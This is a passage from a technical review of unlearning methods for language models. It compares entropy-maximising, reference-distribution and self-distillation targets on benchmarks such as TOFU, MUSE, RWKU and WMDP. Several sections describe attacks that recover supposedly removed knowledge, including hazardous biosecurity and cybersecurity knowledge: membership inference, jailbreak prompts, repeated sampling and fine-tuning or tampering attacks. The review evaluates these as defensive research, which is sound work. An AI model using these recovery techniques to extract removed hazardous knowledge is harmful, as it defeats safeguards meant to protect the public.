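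PALU also makes the deleted text too improbable. Zhai and colleagues ran membership inference attacks that use loss to try to separate the forget set from unseen text. On Llama 3.1, the attack's AUROC was 0.36 for the retrained model and 0.14 for PALU. An attacker can reverse the rule to turn PALU's 0.14 into 0.86. In the version published at ACL, Zhai and colleagues describe PALU's low score as better privacy than retraining provides. In their revised version, they drop the claim and explain that the deleted examples may now look less likely than ordinary unseen text.

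### Changing fewer weights

*Get Confused Cautiously* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2024) introduces EMSO, which maximises entropy on memorised passages without a retain set and trains only two of the model's weight matrices. To choose them, EMSO computes two gradients for each attention and feed-forward matrix, one for raising entropy and one for memorising the passage. It selects the two matrices where the entropy gradient is large and points away from memorisation.

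They tested it on GPT-Neo models with 15,000 passages that these models can recite. In the smallest model, training every weight to maximise entropy lowered MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, from 0.70 to 0.39. Training only the selected matrices lowered it to 0.60, with slightly more forgetting. Gradient ascent reduced MAUVE to 0.006 even when it changed only two matrices.

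EMSO causes only partial forgetting. In the largest model, the share of positions where the top prediction matched the memorised text fell from 97% to 70%. One reason may be that EMSO's gradient is weak when the model is nearly certain of a token, since larger models memorise more firmly. Zhang and colleagues present small gradients as an advantage over cross-entropy with a uniform target, which they consider unstable. Much of that difference arises because they sum the cross-entropy over the vocabulary instead of averaging it, which multiplies its gradient by about 50,000. With the average, the gradient on any logit never exceeds 1.

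Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ALTER*, use entropy only to decide which tokens to unlearn. They observe that a model's next-token entropy is high where a connecting word such as "however" could come next and low where a fact belongs. Their method sends high- and low-entropy tokens to different parts of a LoRA module and applies the forget loss to the low-entropy ones. That loss lowers the right token's probability and raises the next-best token's, which trains the model toward a plausible substitute instead of a flat distribution.

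On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, ALTER cut Llama 3's accuracy from 71.2% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give, while its general-knowledge score on MMLU fell from 62.1% to 57.8%. Training on random labels lowered the biology score to 24.7% but also lowered the MMLU score to 23.0%. As with other LoRA methods, removing the added weights would restore the knowledge.

### Sampling the same question many times

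Most of these tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead. Suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer with probability 2% and something harmless otherwise. Greedy decoding never reveals the answer, but the probability that it appears at least once in 64 independent samples is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

To keep this below 1%, the probability per sample would have to be under about 0.016%.

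In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found leaks in a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, although greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone. They used repeated samples to compute an upper confidence bound on the probability that the next reply leaks the answer. The bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A tight bound requires many samples. If none of 1,024 samples leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is still about 0.3% per reply, which allows up to a 17% chance of at least one leak in the next 64 replies.

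Their remedy is the opposite of Yuan and colleagues'. They add the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set to the NPO loss, so that training minimises this entropy and puts nearly all the probability on one reply. A second term slightly raises entropy on the retain set to keep other answers varied. If the model's average confidence in a reply passes a threshold, the system also switches to greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. In tests on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small open model, stronger entropy minimisation nearly eliminated variation between samples with little effect on utility.

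Either minimising or maximising entropy can stop leaks in sampled replies. Minimising entropy works if the one remaining reply is harmless, but if that reply leaks, every sample does. It also makes the model confidently wrong, so it is as badly calibrated as possible on the forgotten facts. Maximising entropy makes every particular reply improbable. If each token of a five-token answer had the 0.98% average probability that ME+GD left, the whole answer would appear about once in ten billion samples. However, the other replies are unreadable.

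Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks grow with repeated sampling. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k samples, where 0 means that a reply reveals nothing and 1 that it reveals the full answer. To estimate it, they draw n samples, with n larger than k, and average over all possible subsets of size k. If each reply either leaks or doesn't, and c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

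1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On TOFU, leakage rose steeply with k for all the earlier methods they compared. They attribute this to the way one token leads to the next. If sampling happens to produce the first token of the answer, the model becomes confident about the rest, so a 2% chance at the first token is nearly a 2% chance of the whole answer.

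One of their examples concerns a news story about a Polish bus route renumbered from 666 to 669. Under greedy decoding, models unlearned with NPO and two other methods gave irrelevant replies. In 64 samples at temperature 0.2, which strongly favors the top token, each model produced "669" at least once. For a token to have a 1% chance per sample at that temperature, its probability at temperature 1 must be around 40% of the top token's. The right answer was therefore probably a close runner-up at some point in the reply.

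But the model retrained without the story also produced "669" in 64 samples. The question mentions route 666, so a nearby number is an easy guess. As with the 20-candidate attacks of Patil and colleagues, a leak means little unless its rate is compared with the retrained model's.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object to minimising entropy because it makes all the model's replies less varied, although only the sensitive ones need to be removed. Their method, RULE, samples the current model's replies to each forget question in every epoch, adds the most revealing ones to the forget set and trains on the enlarged set. On TOFU, RULE kept leakage close to zero even with 128 samples per question. This is probably less leakage than a retrained model would produce by chance.

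## Reference distributions in place of uniform ones

Language models trained toward a uniform distribution, as with ME+GD, tend to answer questions about forgotten people with strings of symbols, whereas a model that never learned the facts would guess. Several methods therefore try to estimate that model's predictions and use them as the target. For image classifiers, datamodels can supply such a target for each example, but this requires first training thousands of networks. The methods for language models need only one or two models, but their estimates are much rougher.

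### "Who's Harry Potter?"

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) was an early and influential attempt. To make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model that had never read them would have predicted for each token. They rejected gradient ascent because most tokens don't depend on the books. In "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly makes the model unlearn the meaning of "my name is".

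They combine two estimates. For the first, they train a copy of the model further on the books, which makes it even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. Tokens whose logits rise during this training probably depend on the books, so the method lowers them:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

v_baseline and v_reinforced are the logits of the original and the further-trained model, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α is 5. Suppose further training raises the logit of "Ron" from 12 to 13 and lowers that of "Tom" from 9 to 8. The formula gives "Ron" 12 − 5 × 1 = 7 and leaves "Tom" at 9, so "Tom" becomes the top prediction.

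The estimate fails if further training merely shifts the model's prediction from one character to another. If Hermione's logit rises and Ron's falls slightly, the formula lowers only Hermione's logit, and "Ron" becomes more likely than before. Further training also changes little when the original model is already almost certain.

The second estimate handles those cases by changing the text. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with a generic replacement for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model's predictions on the altered text then serve as estimates for the unaltered text. In the full method, these predictions replace v_baseline in the formula.

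Eldan and Russinovich keep only the top token of the resulting estimate and train on it as an ordinary label. Because they use a reference distribution only to choose the labels and don't train the model to match it, the model can become more confident. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the original model's top prediction was "magic", at 22%, and after 120 training steps it was "the", at 57%.

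The training took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama 2's original training. A familiarity score, based on how often the model's continuations of 300 prompts contained material from the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Using the further-trained model without the replacements had no effect on simple prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". Using the replacements alone reached the same familiarity score but lowered benchmark accuracy more than combining the two did.

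### Later tests of the Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for leftover knowledge. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten prompts on it, and two of the replies named Harry Potter. One of these correctly gave the Harry Potter series as the source of the word "muggle" but named Terry Pratchett as the author.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the model more systematically. Jailbreak prompts modestly raised its familiarity score, as did adding a summary of the books to the prompt. The results on 1,239 trivia questions were more damaging to the method. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better than the original when writing short answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score overstates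 how well the method works, because a model can get a low score by avoiding the books' vocabulary when it continues a story, which is close to what the training taught. The model had also become less familiar with related subjects such as English mythology.

The evidence from other languages is mixed. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still scored below the original, although the original also did poorly. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that simple questions in Russian easily drew out facts about the characters and novels. Both results can be true because those facts were basic, such as that J. K. Rowling wrote the novels.

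A model trained without the books would still learn some of this from Wikipedia and newspapers. Eldan and Russinovich make the same point about the leaks they found. The tests by Shostack and by Lynch and colleagues have no such model as a baseline, so the muggle reply is hard to judge. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses ICLM-7B, which was not trained on the series, as a stand-in. The trivia result is stronger evidence, because a model trained without the books would be unlikely to match one trained on them.

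### Averaging over many names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, keep the idea of replacing names but train on the whole distribution. To make a model forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replace his name with those of 20 other people in turn and average the model's predictions:

p̂(y | x) = (1/N) Σ_n p(y | x with the name changed to c_n)

Before averaging, the method moves any probability on the replacement name back to "Wattenbach". Without this step, the original method could train a model to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon". Since only one name changes, the model should still give the correct location of Wattenbach's birthplace, even though the birthplace appears in the same document.

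After Llama-2-7B-chat had unlearned people in this way, it answered over 90% of questions about them by saying that the information was unavailable, although the training texts contained no refusals. These answers result from the averaging. If the model is asked about 20 people born in different towns, and for each person gives the correct town a probability of 90% and an admission of ignorance 10%, then each town averages 4.5% and the admission averages 10%, which makes it the most likely answer.

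The averaged target also resembles a calibrated guess. If a person could be any one of 20 people, each born in a different town, a calibrated guess gives each town a probability of 5%. But on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, a single replacement name matched the retrained model better than an average did. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over more names made the output flatter, whereas the retrained model's output was more peaked. The retrained model usually gives one definite, made-up answer, so a target that closely imitates it would not necessarily be well calibrated.

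### Three ways to lower one token

Replacing names requires a list of what to replace. A simpler approach, self-distillation, starts from the model's own prediction at each position of the forgotten text and changes the logit of only one token, the one that actually comes next (y). Three methods differ in how they set it:

- **UNDIAL**, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, subtracts a constant γ from the logit. This multiplies the token's probability by e^(−γ) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.
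- **Unilogit**, from Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, sets the logit to log[Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k) / (K − 1)]. The token's exponential then equals the average of the others, so its probability is exactly 1/K.
- **CE-U**, from Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, sets the logit to −∞, which makes the probability zero.

All three leave the ratios between the other tokens unchanged. The table shows their effect on an invented prediction for "Harry's best friend is", with a vocabulary of five names. The last row is a guess at what a model never trained on the books might predict.

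| Target | Ron | Hermione | Draco | Tom | Sarah | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| Unilogit | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| CE-U | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Never read the books | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

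The three self-distillation targets all make "Hermione" the most likely answer, an answer only someone who knew the books would give. The uniform target is closer to the last row, with a KL divergence of 0.53 nats from it, compared with about 1.9 for UNDIAL and Unilogit. This advantage depends on the tiny vocabulary, in which every token is a plausible name. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the uniform target would give almost all the probability to tokens that aren't names.

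With a realistic vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, Unilogit and CE-U are nearly the same, since 1/32,000 is close to zero. UNDIAL behaves differently because it lowers the odds of every token to be forgotten by the same factor, however certain the model is. A small γ therefore has little effect on the facts that the model has memorised best. A token with a probability of 99.99% would still have 99.8% in the target distribution with γ = 3, compared with 31% with γ = 10.

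The methods also differ in which model supplies the target probabilities for the other tokens. UNDIAL computes its targets once, from the original model, so training has a fixed endpoint. Unilogit and CE-U recompute them from the current model at every step. CE-U's gradient is p_y on the logit of the forgotten token and p_k − p_k/(1 − p_y) = −p_k · p_y/(1 − p_y) on every other logit. The corresponding gradients for gradient ascent are 1 − p_y and −p_k, so CE-U's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by p_y/(1 − p_y).

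At any single position, CE-U moves the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it pushes harder when the model is certain and stops once the token has become improbable. Unilogit behaves similarly, although it minimises a KL divergence with the model's own distribution as the first argument. If the target is held constant within each step, Unilogit's gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by p_y · log[(K − 1)p_y/(1 − p_y)], which reaches zero when p_y = 1/K. Both methods have the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks, but they still tend to pass probability to the next most likely token.

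### UNDIAL's results

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that GPT-Neo models can recite. The table shows results for the 125-million-parameter model. The extraction score measures how many three-token sequences in the model's continuations also appear in the memorised text, and a higher MAUVE means more human-like text.

| Method | Extraction score | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
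| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 |

NPO did slightly better than UNDIAL at moderate forgetting but collapsed after one more epoch. UNDIAL hardly changed between γ = 10 and γ = 30, as expected, because the forgotten token's target probability is already close to zero at γ = 10. But its perplexity nearly quadrupled, so the stronger settings did considerable harm.

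The larger models forgot less than the extraction score suggests. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share of positions where the top prediction matched the memorised text fell from 95% to 80% with γ = 3 and to 78% with γ = 10. If training had reached its target with γ = 10, the memorised token would have remained the top prediction only where its logit had exceeded the next highest by more than 10. That is probably true of far fewer than 78% of positions, so training seems to have stopped well short of the target.

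*OpenUnlearning* (2025), an independent comparison on TOFU, gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each. UNDIAL came third on an overall score that combines forgetting, privacy and utility. It scored 0.42, behind RMU (0.52) and SimNPO (0.53), a simplified form of NPO, while NPO itself scored 0.15. The ranking changed considerably when the three measures were combined in other ways. UNDIAL's forgetting score was 0.27, close to the retrained model's 0.31, whereas NPO's was well above it at 0.52.

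### Unilogit's results and sensitivity to settings

Vasilev and colleagues compared Unilogit with other methods on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, using Llama 2 7B. All the unlearning methods in the table also train on retained articles. The scores measure word overlap with the correct text or answer.

| Method | Completing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
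|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained model | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| ME+GD | 40.2 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 8, low learning rate | 40.8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4, high learning rate | 21.2 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | 50.9 |

Unilogit has the best balance here, but it leads ME+GD by only two points on forgotten articles and one on retained articles. On questions about forgotten articles, it closed just over a third of the gap to the retrained model. A membership inference measure, which is 0 for the retrained model and −99.8 for the original, was still about −99.8 after Unilogit. An attacker could therefore tell almost as easily as before that the articles had been in the training data.

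RWKU is a benchmark of facts about famous people, and "neighbours" are related facts that the model should keep. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the methods had no retained data to train on.

| Method | Learning rate | Forgotten facts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.3 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 | 60.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.1 | 76.0 |
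| UNDIAL | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.6 | 76.3 |
| UNDIAL | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.2 | 65.5 |
| Unilogit | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.4 | 65.7 |
| Unilogit | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 | 43.2 |

Unilogit forgot about as much as NPO while keeping more of the neighbouring facts. Its learning rate needs careful tuning, although Vasilev and colleagues describe the method as robust and it has no γ to tune. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 22 points. In the team's in-house test on sellers' listings, the score on other sellers' items fell from 80.8 to 78.2 in one Unilogit run and to 25.8 in another.

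UNDIAL's stability is less useful, because a learning rate 50 times higher barely increased forgetting but still damaged the neighbours. A fixed reduction in the logit may be too small for facts about very famous people, which the model knows well. Maximum entropy did almost nothing on RWKU or in the sellers test. This may be because researchers proposing a rival method tuned it poorly, or because the entropy loss has a weak gradient when a model is nearly certain.

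CE-U's results depend heavily on when training stops. Yang trained Llama 2 7B on TOFU without retained data. With 10% of the authors deleted, forget quality (the p-value of a test against the retrained model) was 10⁻⁸ after one epoch, 0.72 after two and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after three. Utility had fallen from 0.55 to 0.06 by the second epoch, so no stopping point gave both high forget quality and high utility. With 1% deleted, CE-U reached a forget quality of 0.16 with a utility of 0.61, but that test has only 40 questions and can easily miss a difference from the retrained model.

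### Do related facts keep their probability?

In the five-name example, the target retains the knowledge that Harry's friends include Hermione. None of these papers directly measures whether a trained model also retains synonyms and related answers. Dong and colleagues say the purpose of UNDIAL is to move the model to its second choice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that it does happen. The MUSE-News questions ask about the articles' content in different words, and the unlearned models answered them much better than the retrained one. Too little training could also explain this, since UNDIAL scored below the retrained model when run with a high learning rate. In one of Yang's examples, an invented author's books included *A Handbook of Karachi Minerals*, and after CE-U the model instead named *A Handbook of Marine Biology*. The new title has the same form but a different subject, although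 a model that never knew the author might guess a similar title.

Vasilev and colleagues checked this more directly by measuring the KL divergence between each method's targets and the retrained model's predictions on 100 forgotten passages. UNDIAL's targets were no closer to the retrained model's predictions than the original model's were, and a larger γ moved them further away. Unilogit's targets got closer as training went on, and its final outputs were closer than those of UNDIAL or NPO. Recomputing the targets from the current model therefore seems to help, even though that model still contains much of the knowledge being unlearned.

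UNDIAL's poor result probably comes more from how it treats ordinary words than from synonyms. A model that has never seen a passage can still predict many of its ordinary words, but UNDIAL lowers their probabilities too, which repeats the "my name is" problem. Dong and colleagues also tried a version that changes only nouns and names, and it preserved fluency better for the same amount of forgetting.

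Restricting the loss to nouns still leaves Hermione as the best answer. To lower her probability as well, a method needs evidence that she belongs to the forgotten material, which Eldan and Russinovich get from their further-trained model. A later method, RKLD, applies their logit formula and trains on the whole resulting distribution instead of its top token. In tests by Vasilev and colleagues, it scored 55.0 on MUSE-News questions about forgotten articles, slightly worse than Unilogit. On RWKU, it lowered the score on forgotten facts to 28.1, but the score on neighbouring facts also fell, to 33.4. Further training on a person's biography presumably raises the logits of related people and places too, so the formula suppresses facts the model was supposed to keep.

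## Fine-tuning tests of whether knowledge was removed

A relearning test needs a control, because fine-tuning a model on forgotten facts can also teach it those facts from scratch. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested speech models that had learned German and then lost it while learning another language. They relearned German to a fixed level of accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than control models, whose lost language was English. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers. Without the control, nobody would have noticed a difference this small. But a control for a fact that a language model learned in pretraining requires pretraining a second model without that fact, which is usually too expensive.

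### Removal as zero mutual information

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in terms of a model's weights rather than its outputs. In the paper's example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but one can imagine a world where it was founded in 1949 and a model trained on that world's text. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably between the two worlds.

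Formally, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, and θ the weights after the original training, which depend on Y. An unlearning procedure U removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the organisation does could rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning one fact shouldn't remove that sort of general knowledge.

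### Retraining on four fifths of the facts

Nobody can measure this mutual information directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They choose independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help with guessing the others. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths (T), and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth (V). For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 can't teach a model when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

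The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Contents | How they kept the facts independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Used unrelated events |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Put different subject categories in T and V |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity | Cut 3,260 questions to 785 by removing those that overlapped or tested a skill |
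| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | Generated the years at random |

The model already knew many of the answers in the first three datasets from pretraining, but Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. To check independence, they also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its accuracy on V was at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

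They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact however it is asked for. Their main measure is the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

This ratio can overstate recovery because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scores 60% and guessing scores 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%, so the model has 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of 42%.

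### Pretrained facts came back, but birthdays often did not

Deeb and Roger tested three methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU pushes the model's hidden states on the forget set toward a random vector. Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on false statements. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

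For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough on the Years dataset to reduce retained accuracy to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates. The need to preserve other abilities therefore can't explain why the facts survived.

On the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer fell below 35%. Since no model can score above 100%, their accuracy on V was also below 35%, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. By this test, the two methods removed most of what fine-tuning had taught.

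In an earlier version of the paper, retraining did recover the facts in the birthday dataset, but some names in that dataset appeared more than once with different years. The result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them. In a post about the first version, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger wrote that no technique came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any dataset. That claim no longer holds for the birthday dataset.

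A further experiment makes the corrected result more convincing. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held the facts. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on other people's. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays even when only some people's are hidden.

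Deeb and Roger suggest that fine-tuning may make relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, such as TOFU, overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove facts learned in pretraining. But even facts learned in fine-tuning can return after unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) unlearned TOFU facts with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB until the models no longer produced certain keywords, and fine-tuning on harmless data then brought those keywords back. How much returned depended on the data and on how long unlearning had lasted, so one birthday dataset is not enough to establish a general rule.

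### Training on every wrong answer

Random Incorrect Answer (RIA) is the closest of the three methods to training toward a flat distribution. It trains the model on one sentence for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question. If the options for the year of Juan Carlos's accession are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, RIA uses three sentences that put it in 1971, 1973 and 1978. Averaged over these sentences, the target gives each wrong year a probability of one third and the right year, 1975, a probability of zero. Its entropy is log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, compared with 1.39 for a uniform distribution over all four options and zero for training on a single wrong answer.

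RIA therefore doesn't teach the model one definite falsehood, but its target still identifies the right answer, as random labels do if they never include the true class. The choice of training sentences depends on which answer is true, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the method can itself add information about Y to the weights. Similarly, Roger points out in his post that an attacker who noticed that every fact had been replaced with its opposite could swap the answers back.

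On pretrained facts, RIA lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did, and retraining then recovered most of the original accuracy for all three. On the birthdays, RIA did about as well as gradient difference and much better than RMU. Applying the loss only to the year instead of the whole sentence made no significant difference.

Roger still considers false facts a promising approach. If a model learned many false statements and could not tell them from the true ones, its knowledge of the subject would be nearly useless. The RIA results suggest that a few false sentences per fact are not enough to have this effect on facts learned in pretraining. Roger also notes that such a model could mislead ordinary users, which is an ethical problem.

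### Is the test too strict, or not strict enough?

A reader of Roger's post suggested that the test might be too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed, the gap left behind could reflect what was missing, and a little new material might let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily recover the facts from such a gap, an attacker might be able to as well. The objection is also weaker when the facts are independent, because knowing one random birthday doesn't help the model infer another.

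The opposite worry, that the test could miss knowledge the model still has, seems more serious. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not bring back V. Deeb and Roger therefore treat low accuracy after retraining as stronger evidence of removal than earlier tests give, but not as proof. The test also can't assess a broad skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts. Even so, retraining can reveal knowledge that other tests miss. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

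### The maximum-entropy baseline

Deeb and Roger did not test maximum-entropy unlearning, but Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues used it as a baseline on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They wanted protections that would survive in open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Their baseline works like ME+GD.

They measured accuracy on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table gives percentage accuracy after unlearning and after fine-tuning, averaged over 26 fine-tuning set-ups for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Guessing would give 25%. Min Posterior lowers the probability of each correct token without naming a replacement, and LLMU raises the loss on the forget texts. TAR is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues propose.

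| Method | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum entropy | 33.2 → 65.8 | 50.0 → 45.7 | 28.7 → 41.7 |
| Min Posterior | 50.4 → 66.0 | 49.5 → 47.5 | 41.8 → 41.9 |
| LLMU | 29.9 → 61.3 | 30.1 → 44.3 | 27.6 → 41.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 → 64.9 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 42.2 |
| TAR | 28.1 → 35.2 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

Maximum-entropy unlearning cut biosecurity accuracy by 37 points, and fine-tuning restored 87% of that loss. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning restored 73% of the loss. Chemistry accuracy rose by about two points after unlearning, so we can't tell from the chemistry results whether entropy training hides knowledge or removes it. The forget texts don't seem to be the reason chemistry accuracy didn't fall, because LLMU used the same texts and lowered it to 30.1%.

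Before fine-tuning, specifying the whole distribution lowered accuracy much more than Min Posterior did in biosecurity and cybersecurity. This drop means that it changed the top-ranked answers and didn't just flatten the outputs. After fine-tuning, however, the four methods other than TAR were within five points of each other in every subject, so the choice of output target had little effect on how much accuracy returned.

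These experiments lack the independence between fine-tuning and test data that Deeb and Roger built into theirs. Some of the fine-tuning data covered the same subject as the test, so part of the recovery could be new learning. But new learning probably doesn't explain most of the recovery. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight methods for unlearning biosecurity knowledge, including RMU. For six of them, a single training step could raise accuracy by more than 25 points, and one step is far too little to teach a model a field it doesn't know.

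### Entropy after simulated fine-tuning

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, also uses entropy, but it measures the entropy after fine-tuning instead of before. It begins with an ordinary unlearning step that pushes hidden states toward random vectors. Training then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures a loss on the resulting weights, and changes the original weights to reduce that loss. The objective is

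min_θ λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss and L_retain protects other abilities. For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative entropy of the predictions on separate forget texts. The defender is therefore looking for weights from which fine-tuning still leads to a flat distribution.

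An obvious alternative for L_TR is the negative of the attacker's own cross-entropy loss, which earlier work on smaller models had used. Tamirisa and colleagues argue against it partly because it is unbounded, like the loss in gradient ascent, which can make training diverge. Even when they capped it, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high only at the start of the simulated fine-tuning, and the attacker's loss then fell quickly. With entropy, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

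TAR's stated aim is to keep the attacker's loss high throughout fine-tuning, not just at the start. A model with a near-uniform output distribution always has a high cross-entropy loss, about 11.8 nats whichever token comes next, but a model can also reach a high loss by being confident in one wrong token. An adapted version of the earlier method, with capped cross-entropy, scored 50.6% on biosecurity after fine-tuning, compared with 35.2% for TAR. The adapted method also did worse on general knowledge.

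TAR's protection reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 points across the three versions. In the biosecurity version, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, whereas maximum-entropy unlearning lowered it only to 65.0%.

The low accuracy after fine-tuning is also poor evidence that TAR removed the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues trained one version without the initial unlearning step, and it scored 47.3% on biosecurity before fine-tuning and 35.5% on average afterwards. That model had some of the knowledge, so the later score must partly reflect damage done by fine-tuning. They also report that when hazardous knowledge stayed inaccessible after an attack, accuracy on retained subjects was low too. This may be acceptable for a safeguard, since the attacker is left with a damaged model. But if a model is too damaged to answer ordinary questions, its failure on hazardous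 ones doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

### Later evaluations of TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original fine-tuning tests several times each. The results varied widely, and the best run of each test recovered more than 60% accuracy on biosecurity, close to the level before unlearning, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. An attacker needs only one successful run, so the average in the table is not enough to rule out recovery.

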